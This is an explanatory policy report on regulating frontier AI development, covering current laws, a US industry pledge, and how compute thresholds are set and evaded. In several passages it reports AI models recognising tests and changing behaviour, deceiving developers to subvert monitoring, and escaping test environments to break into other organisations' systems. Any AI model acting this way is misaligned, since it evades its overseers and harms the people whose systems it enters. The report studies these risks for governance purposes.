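# Regulating frontier AI research: what a first step would need to cover, and what to do about jurisdictions that do not comply

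## What does it mean to regulate AI research, and who counts as non-compliant?

Frontier AI is general-purpose AI at or near the highest capability that exists at a given time. A small number of companies build it. Regulating frontier AI research means putting binding duties or limits on how those companies develop their models. These rules take effect earlier than more familiar laws, which govern how organizations such as hospitals or banks may use a finished product.

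Supporters of such rules are mostly concerned about misuse, in which people use a model to cause harm, and loss of human control, in which a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, gives examples of both: a model might enable a non-expert to design and make a biological or chemical weapon, or might evade its overseers by deceiving them. Criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, which announced the expert assessment that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs.

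Experts still dispute how bad the worst cases could be and how likely they are. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who drew on a series of workshops in 2023, reported that experts disagreed widely about when the severe risks would arrive, and even whether they would. The white paper's case does not depend on resolving that disagreement. In their short summary of the paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager called the probability that the next generation of models would have such capabilities "ambiguous", but still high enough to justify targeted rules.

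### From forbidden knowledge to regulated models

Proposals to restrict dangerous research, including AI research, predate today's frontier models. Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in Wired (2000) for relinquishment, by which he meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He had genetics, nanotechnology and robotics in mind, and was encouraged by the United States' unilateral abandonment of biological weapons. But he recognized that these technologies had large commercial markets, and that the harder it was to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, the harder it would be to verify that people had given it up. Four years later the American judge Richard Posner, in the book *Catastrophe*, proposed a law under which a federal board would review research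 projects in dangerous fields and forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival. *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*, a page from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects passages in which Posner expected robots of more than human intelligence within decades and thought that slowing technology down might be the right response to this class of accidents. But Parson (2007), reviewing the book in *The Big One*, noted that Posner quickly set aside superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of intellectual work) because it would need decades of further science, and focused his analysis on asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism.

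By 2014 there were enough such proposals to survey. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) grouped Posner's board with others under the heading "regulate research". They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean systems that perform at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. The most detailed plan they found was a treaty, which they credit to Wilson, under which an expert body would decide whether a line of research gave "a reasonable level of concern" and member states would then have to regulate or suspend it. They supported regulation in general, chiefly because they considered an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes, but admitted that they did not know which form would work. They also thought regulation was unlikely to come soon. In the 2023 white paper, Anderljung and colleagues proposed rules for one class of product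 and the process that yields it, whereas Joy had wanted to limit knowledge and Posner's board would have judged research projects of any kind. Since a frontier model was likely to cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more in computing, they expected the rules to apply to a handful of rich companies and almost no one else. Some of them worked for such companies (Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft), and the summary concedes that suspicion on this ground is healthy.

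### How a frontier model comes about

Work on a new model starts with research into better algorithms and data, mostly through experiments much smaller than the final model. A rule at this stage would have to cover ideas and small experiments, so whether the law can reach research at all needs separate treatment.

The next stage is the large training run, which can take several months. A cluster of specialised chips processes a very large amount of text and other data, usually with the objective of predicting the next word or part of a word, and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The usual measure of a run is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Before the run begins, regulators could require a notice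 of the plan or an assessment of its risks. They could also act partway through. Developers commonly save copies of an unfinished model to see how training is going, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest that it may be sensible to require tests on these copies, so that a dangerous ability does not emerge mid-run and grow or spread before anyone looks for it.

According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, developers increasingly improve their models through post-training, which refines a model for particular tasks after the main training run. A rule that counted only the computation used in the main run would therefore miss a growing part of what makes a model capable.

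Testing continues during and after this work. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, to judge its risks. It is a natural point for a rule because the developer has a specific model to examine and has not yet released it. However, some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, as AAP reported from the 2026 assessment, so a good result is weaker evidence than it looks.

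Before releasing a model, a developer's own staff usually use it for a while, including in AI research. Anderljung and colleagues point out that this internal use blurs the line between development and deployment. Developers may never put some models on general sale, because they prefer to use them to create intellectual property and sell that. Thieves can also take a model before release. A rule that starts at release may therefore start too late, and the argument for regulating development rests largely on this point.

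Developers release models in two main ways. They may keep the model on their own servers and let customers send it requests, or publish it as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A developer can switch off its servers but cannot recall parameters once they are published. Parameters can also become public without the developer's consent. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within a week users had posted the parameters on several websites against Meta's terms. A model's risks can change even after an orderly release, as people find new ways to adapt it or combine it with other software, so a rule can also require the developer to keep monitoring the model and test it again.

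### The kinds of rule, from lenient to strict

Reporting is the mildest form of regulation. Developers tell a regulator or the public what they are building and how they manage its risks, much as listed companies in the United States have had to file financial reports since 1934. These reports often cover the developer's safety framework, a published account of which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

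A duty of care goes further and obliges the developer to take adequate precautions. Anderljung and colleagues proposed that developers should at least assess each model for dangerous capabilities and controllability, let outside experts examine it, use the findings to decide whether and how to deploy it, and reassess it when new information comes in. An authority would punish failures after the fact with fines, public naming or, in serious cases, exclusion from the market.

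Licensing forbids an activity until an authority has approved it. The activity may be release, as with medicines, or training. Approval at the development stage is rarer, but there are precedents. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins there must register with the government and submit to inspection. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licences for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches appear inadequate, and they thought licensing the systems of 2023 might be too burdensome.

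A cap is a limit on training compute, capability or hardware that no developer may exceed, however careful. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite a drastic version from the writer Berglas, who wanted governments to outlaw more powerful processors and destroy some existing ones. Anderljung and colleagues mention a related but much milder measure, a standard against large jumps in capability from one model generation to the next.

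The strictest form of regulation is a halt, which stops an activity altogether, permanently or until some condition is met, such as a solution to a stated safety problem.

The strictness of a rule and the stage at which it applies are separate choices, but people often confuse the two when they argue about "regulating research". For example, a duty to report plans for a training run is a lenient rule that applies early, while a licence requirement for release is a strict rule that applies late and would not cover a model that its developer keeps for internal use. Drafters must also decide whom the rule applies to. A compute threshold applies it to individual models, while an entity-based trigger applies it to a company because of its size or research spending, regardless of which models the company is working on.

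### Why the first step may differ from the final regime

The first step is the first set of binding rules on frontier AI development that a government or group of governments adopts. These rules can differ from the regime they eventually want. For example, a government that expects to need a licensing system may not yet have the staff to judge applications, or may not yet know what to require from applicants.

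Toner and Fist made the fullest case for starting by collecting information. They proposed a register of frontier models, in which developers would record the training compute, key facts about the data and design, test results, and their risk-management and security practices. Developers would have to register a model before it could legally be sold or used. Toner and Fist gave three reasons for not requiring more at first: risk management for frontier AI had no mature best practices, regulators had little capacity, and a heavy burden would drive developers to build systems that fell outside the rules. A register would meanwhile help the government build expertise. Posner had similarly argued in 2004 that dedicated efforts on AI could wait while people gathered information. Anderljung and colleagues were more open to licensing, but they also warned that premature rules might lock in a poor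 understanding of the technology.

The objection is that a register by itself prevents nothing. A regulator may learn from it that a developer has trained a dangerous model and protects it badly, but have no power to act before the model is stolen. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss the suggestion that governments will act only after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that makes the prospect of AGI plain to everyone. The interval between such an event and full human-level AI might be short, considerably shorter than the time needed to negotiate an arms-control treaty. A government that waits for this evidence before strengthening its rules may therefore act too late.

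Even on Toner and Fist's own account, a first step could have required more than information. They judged security against theft the closest of the stricter duties to being ready for legislation, because existing standards for other software apply to it almost directly. The case for waiting is stronger where nobody knows what a good precaution looks like, but even there it has weakened, unevenly, since 2023. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described how developers were combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring by November 2025, so there is now some practice for a rule to codify. However, duties that depend on test results are harder to write because models can recognise tests.

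### Four kinds of non-compliance

Nobody can be non-compliant until a rule exists, and what counts as non-compliance depends on who has accepted the rule. A non-compliant jurisdiction is a state that has not accepted the rules, or one that has accepted them but does not follow or enforce them. Companies and smaller groups can also escape the rules. The four cases below call for different responses.

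A state that never joins the agreement does not breach it, so the members have no legal complaint against that state under the agreement. It may stay out because it wants an economic or military advantage, doubts the danger, or distrusts those who wrote the rules. People disagree about whether such a state defeats the purpose of everyone else's restraint.

A state may join an agreement and then run a secret programme in breach of it. The remedy is verification, in which parties check that others are complying. Sotala and Yampolskiy report the worry that AGI would be much easier to develop unnoticed than nuclear weapons, which need a substantial infrastructure. They answer that cutting-edge research tends to require major investments, which even modest surveillance might detect. Their answer seems stronger than the worry in the case of frontier models, which need large clusters of chips, at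 least while training remains so expensive.

A state may join an agreement in good faith and pass the required law, but fail to enforce it because its regulator lacks experts or is unwilling to act against a national champion. To address this risk, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body that would certify states, rather than firms, for the quality of their oversight, as the standards organisations for aviation and shipping do. The body could also monitor companies on behalf of states that want help. This would do a lot for governments that lack capacity, but very little for those that lack the will to enforce.

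Finally, a firm or group may move or hide. Moving a regulated activity to places where the rules do not apply is called leakage. Critics of technology bans have long predicted it, and Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the argument that outlawing a technology only sends it to other countries. A developer can also stay where it is and conceal its work. Toner and Fist foresaw companies finding creative ways to count their training compute, or spreading the work over scattered, less advanced chips that a regulator would struggle to find. A group that steals a finished model does not need a large cluster for training, so it leaves fewer traces. In all these cases, the host government may be willing to enforce the rules but not know that anyone is breaking them.

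A government that trains a dangerous model in its own military laboratory may fall outside all four descriptions. Trager and colleagues limited their scheme to civilian AI, excluding systems built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, because they expected arms control to be slower and harder. Under rules of that scope, such a government could remain fully compliant.

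## What do the rules now in force require?

Five sets of binding rules apply to frontier developers, or will from January 2027: the European Union's AI Act, state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and China's rules for AI services offered to the public. Most require developers to describe their precautions and report serious incidents, but largely let developers choose which precautions to take. The US federal government does not regulate the development of frontier models, as *What Are Frontier AI Models*, an explainer from the Washington think tank Third Way, notes.

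| Rules | Apply to | Main duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Oversight and maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents, secure it | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | European Commission; 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
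| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, protect whistleblowers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Attorney General; $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, file a disclosure statement | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Attorney General and a new state office; $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
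| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, assess and reduce risks, submit to audit | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Start of 2027 |
| China's Interim Measures | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China | Security assessment and algorithm filing, for services able to sway public opinion | Prompt report of unlawful content, no fixed period | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries; fines under other laws, suspension of the service | 15 August 2023 |

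### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law. Its upper tier is for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to do large-scale harm across the EU. A model enters this tier if its training compute exceeds a tenth of the American threshold, or if the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, designates it.

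All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists four further duties for the upper tier: evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating its risks, reporting serious incidents, and maintaining cybersecurity. The Act words these duties broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives the detail. A company that does not sign the code must still meet the Act's duties and show by other means that it does. In July 2025, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign.

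Signatories commit to outside evaluation of their models unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find adequate experts. The second exception could be a large one if qualified evaluators remain scarce. Companies complained that, even with these exceptions, the commitment went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that they should not "grade their own homework".

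The Code's reporting deadlines depend more on an incident's urgency than on its severity. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Developers have had to meet the Act's duties since 2 August 2025, except that models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. From August 2026 the Commission can fine developers, demand documents, test a model, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The table gives the maximum fines under Article 101.

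### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The act applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold, according to the full text reproduced in the legal database AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

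SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework that addresses ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability could pose a catastrophic risk, the precautions tied to those thresholds, the security of unreleased model weights, and the use of outside assessors. The developer chooses the thresholds and precautions, so it could publish an undemanding framework and keep to it without breaking this part of the law. Any failure to follow a more demanding framework would be a violation, which may well lead cautious companies to promise less. The developer may also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

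The statute defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

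Every frontier developer must publish a short report on a new model's intended uses and restrictions when it releases the model. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details but must keep the full version for five years.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The term covers only four kinds of incident: theft of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury, loss of control of a model that has the same result, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model deceiving its own developer to subvert controls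 or monitoring. Deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the Attorney General, federal authorities or a responsible person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

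New York's legislature passed a more demanding bill in June 2025, which the state then revised to be closer to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of SB 53's definitions and requires the safety framework to cover the same ten subjects, but adds that the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles them. The act lacks California's whistleblower protections, an omission CSIS calls a missed opportunity.

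The RAISE Act is stricter in two ways. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred. A large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and paid its share of that office's costs. The statement names the company's main owners and its contacts, and the company must renew it at least every two years. The trade publication The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the state had opened registration.

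The penalties in both states are small for companies of this size. For a company with $10 billion in annual turnover, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million, while California's would be $1 million per violation. A state could allege several violations in one case, but it would need a great many to approach the EU figure. Such companies may worry more about publicity, or about the effect of a violation on a later negligence suit, than about the fine. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, and only against large developers. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must still publish and report, but faces no civil penalty under these provisions if it doesn't.

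### Illinois and China

Illinois goes further than California or New York by making independent assessment compulsory. Its SB 315 has the same reporting deadlines and 50-casualty threshold as California's law. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. CSIS reports that New York's legislators dropped a similar third-party requirement from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition, and that California's added one to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether and how they use outside evaluators.

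China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration reviews these services before launch. The Measures focus largely on unlawful content, which providers must remove and report. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so the Measures would not apply to a developer that trained a very capable model and kept it in-house.

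### The federal position in the United States

The US government relies on a pledge, a two-page text with four points that President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls what is evidently the same text the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a name that uses the administration's new term for AI.

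First, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds. Third, companies should add an independent external auditor or evaluator. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company acts on them.

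The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) also presented the standards as voluntary. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described them as a start.

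The pledge requires more on audits than the laws of California and New York, which do not require any. Those laws could also give the pledge some legal force. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their safety frameworks. If a signatory promised an external audit in its framework and then failed to get one, California's Attorney General could sue. A signatory that left the promise out of its framework would be at much less risk of a lawsuit.

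The government's other arrangements with developers are mostly voluntary. CSIS traces a change of mood to April 2026, when Anthropic began a restricted release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House briefly considered compulsory review before release, but its June order created only a voluntary scheme in which companies can give the government early access to their models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. The government did use a binding power on 12 June, when an export control directive blocked access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, for people who were not US citizens. The directive did not restrict the models' development.

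### Attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration opposes state rules on AI development and has tried to remove them in several ways. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then recommended that federal agencies restrict AI funding for states with burdensome rules. An executive order that December set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined further funding restrictions. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light national law that would pre-empt, or override, state laws.

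An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to override one. The nearest thing to such an act is a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which nobody has formally introduced. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), it would establish a federal framework and, for three years after enactment, pre-empt state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Duball described Congress as at an impasse in September, and quoted House Speaker Mike Johnson's view that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House report on AI.

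The state laws remain in force for now. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act let the state accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal incident-reporting system in place of its own, provided the developer sends the state copies or meets the federal standard in full. SB 53 also pre-empts new rules by California's cities and counties on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### Which kinds of rule governments have chosen

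All of these rules require reporting, and the state laws rely mainly on it. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) defends reporting as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The EU has added a duty of care in the sense used above, because developers in its upper tier must assess and mitigate risks and the Commission can judge whether they have done so. The state laws contain a weaker version, in which each developer defines adequate care and the state holds it to that definition.

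No government has adopted general licensing for training frontier models. China's review of public services comes closest, but it applies when a service launches. New York's ban on operating without a disclosure statement resembles licensing, but the statement contains facts about the company, not an argument that its models are safe. The requirement is closer to the register that Toner and Fist proposed, though theirs would have listed models.

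None of the five regimes caps training compute or capability, or halts development. The Commission could order a model recalled from the European market, but that would not stop the developer from training another. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and in June 2026 CSIS judged that the idea had lost support.

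*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 18 November 2026) recommends baseline standards set by the government, compulsory independent testing throughout training and deployment, power to order an emergency shutdown, and power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human input. These recommendations would need legislation to take effect. Newsom has already signed two narrower laws that prepare for part of the plan. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

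### What is known about compliance

Large developers were already doing much of what the new laws require. According to SB 53, the major companies had voluntarily published safety frameworks, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Twenty companies had promised such frameworks in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. A 2025 comparison by University of Oxford researchers, cited by CSIS, found that several companies' frameworks closely matched the measures in the EU's Code.

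A document that matches the requirements is limited evidence that a company acts safely. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that grades AI companies, found in 2025 that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. Another tracker graded companies on the Seoul commitments and gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or lower. Both assessments came before SB 53 took effect and depend on the graders' own criteria.

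The incidents of 2026 were a harder test of these rules. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. Yet SB 53 did not cover the hack by OpenAI's models, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), and the law's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, called that a mistake. The law's definitions suggest why it did not apply, since an intrusion that injures nobody and causes far less than $1 billion in damage is reportable only if the model also deceived its developer in the way the statute describes. The European Code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach seems to fit such cases better.

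Private plaintiffs have sued under other laws. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, a legal group and a law firm brought a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco. Duball reports that the suit relies on California's computer fraud statute. He also cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months earlier. If that breached OpenAI's own safety framework, only the Attorney General could seek a penalty under SB 53.

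Outsiders cannot yet tell how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53, because the reports are exempt from public records law. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals annually from January 2027, and New York's equivalent reports begin a year later. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, describes producing such evidence as the law's main purpose, since it would let later rules rest on more than companies' assurances. The study also lists decisions that California still has to make, including how detailed a safety framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports.

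## Which developers and models should a first rule cover?

A rule on frontier AI needs a trigger, which is a test for whom the rule binds. The EU, California and New York mainly use training compute. The EU's upper tier starts at 10^25 FLOP, and the two state laws start at 10^26. Legislators could instead use a model's measured capability, or its developer's size or research spending.

Which developers and models a first rule should cover depends on what the rule is for. Toner and Fist point out that "frontier" can mean the models at the cutting edge at a given time, or every model above some fixed level of risk. The first group changes as the field advances but stays small, while the second keeps growing and will in time consist mostly of models far behind the best. Toner and Fist thought the first meaning more workable for regulation, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had used the second.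 *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives a precise version of the first, counting a model or system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks (standard tests of ability) is no more than a year behind the state of the art.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How developers could evade it | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large training runs, even before they start | Capable models that took less computation to train | Favourable counting, or building on an existing model | Mostly the developer; data-centre operators could confirm some figures |
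| Measured capability | Capable models, however their developers made them | Dangers that nobody tests for, and models still in training | Testing little, or testing badly | Skilled evaluators who have access to the model |
| Company size or research spending | All the risky activities of the largest developers | Small or unusually cheap developers | Splitting the company, or relabelling its spending | Accountants and financial regulators |

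### Counting the operations in a training run

For a standard language model, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations.

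Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold and below California's. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is about this size, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Many newer models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N is the number of active parameters. Training a model that has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion per token on the same 15 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds. Using the full trillion in the formula would give a figure twenty times too high.

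Compute has advantages as a trigger for regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that advised the state, notes that there are fairly authoritative ways to measure it, that developers can estimate it before they build a model, and that companies running the computing facilities may be able to confirm it. Capability and revenue are much harder to know in advance. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold exempts small firms without any special provision.

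*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that existing threshold regimes depend on figures reported by developers, and that no jurisdiction it examined had an independent technical means of checking them. In the EU, a provider may estimate training compute from its hardware or from the model's architecture, must be accurate to within 30%, and has two weeks to notify the AI Office after reaching the threshold, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). With that margin, a company whose run used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could in good faith report 8.4 × 10^24, which is below the 10^25 threshold. Outside estimates are less accurate than this margin requires. When Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and it could not confidently rule out that 22 models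 it believed to be under 10^25 FLOP were in fact over it.

The law must also define which computation counts toward the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list some open questions, including whether to count the computation used to generate synthetic training data, whether to count operations twice if they are repeated after a crashed run restarts from a saved copy, and whether all customer use counts as training if a model keeps learning during that use. The AI Act settles part of this. As *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains, Recital 111 counts pre-training (the main training run), synthetic data generation, and fine-tuning, whereas the American executive order of 2023, since repealed, left the status of fine-tuning unclear. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But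 if two states answer such questions differently, the same model could be subject to the law in one and exempt in the other, and companies have a reason to choose whichever method keeps them below the threshold. Toner and Fist compare this to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large transactions into smaller ones.

### How a fixed line ages

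The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a threshold that only the leaders reach today will soon apply to many others. Epoch AI has identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in a list that ends with releases from mid-2025. Of these, only xAI's Grok-3 and, much less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 are estimated to exceed 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a central forecast of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and over 200 by 2030. The forecast leaves out variants made by further training an existing model, so a regulator that counted them separately would have more models to cover.

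Developers need less compute over time to reach a given capability, because algorithms and data improve. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^26 ÷ 3^4, or about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, four years later. That is about an eighth of the compute that would bring a model into the EU's upper tier.

The threefold estimate is older and probably too low. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. At tenfold, the same capability would need only 10^22 FLOP after four years, which is below the 10^23 at which the European Commission begins to treat a model as general-purpose. At twofold, it would need about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. At fiftyfold, it would need less than a millionth of what GPT-4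 took, which suggests that nobody should project the upper end forward for four years.

Other estimates also vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a sixfold gain a year, or ninefold among the most efficient models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how much less compute later developers need to match an existing capability. Its much higher figure depends partly on subjective weights given to different capability levels. All these studies rely on limited public data, especially on post-training.

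They may also overstate how much a small developer gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern and older designs in small experiments and found that the main improvements help more as training runs get larger. For example, switching from an older type of network to a modern one cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 at 10^15 FLOP but by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If that pattern holds at larger scales, part of the measured progress comes from the growth in training runs, and a group with little compute would not fully benefit from it. The evidence for this is thin, since the study extrapolated its results by about five orders of magnitude. Automation might have the opposite effect, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the research behind algorithmic progress is intellectual work that AI may take over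 relatively early.

A threshold therefore needs to move, but the direction depends on what the legislator means by "frontier". A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to rise to 2.5 × 10^27 after two years to follow the largest training runs, but fall to 10^24, on Ho's best guess, to keep covering the same level of capability. Current proposals also differ in direction. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its threshold to spare local firms. Proposed treaties meant to prevent dangerous AI altogether have often set lower thresholds. Of the proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), one would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and regulate it from 10^22, although two others would set their prohibitions at 10^27.

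### What training compute leaves out

Even a compute threshold that moved at the right speed would measure only one source of capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1. It had used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task, to train the model to reason at length before answering. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet Epoch AI thinks its training compute was probably below 10^25 FLOP. A year later, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The EU and California count the operations used in reinforcement learning, but this does not solve the problem, because OpenAI got more capability from each operation and the total could fall while the model improved.

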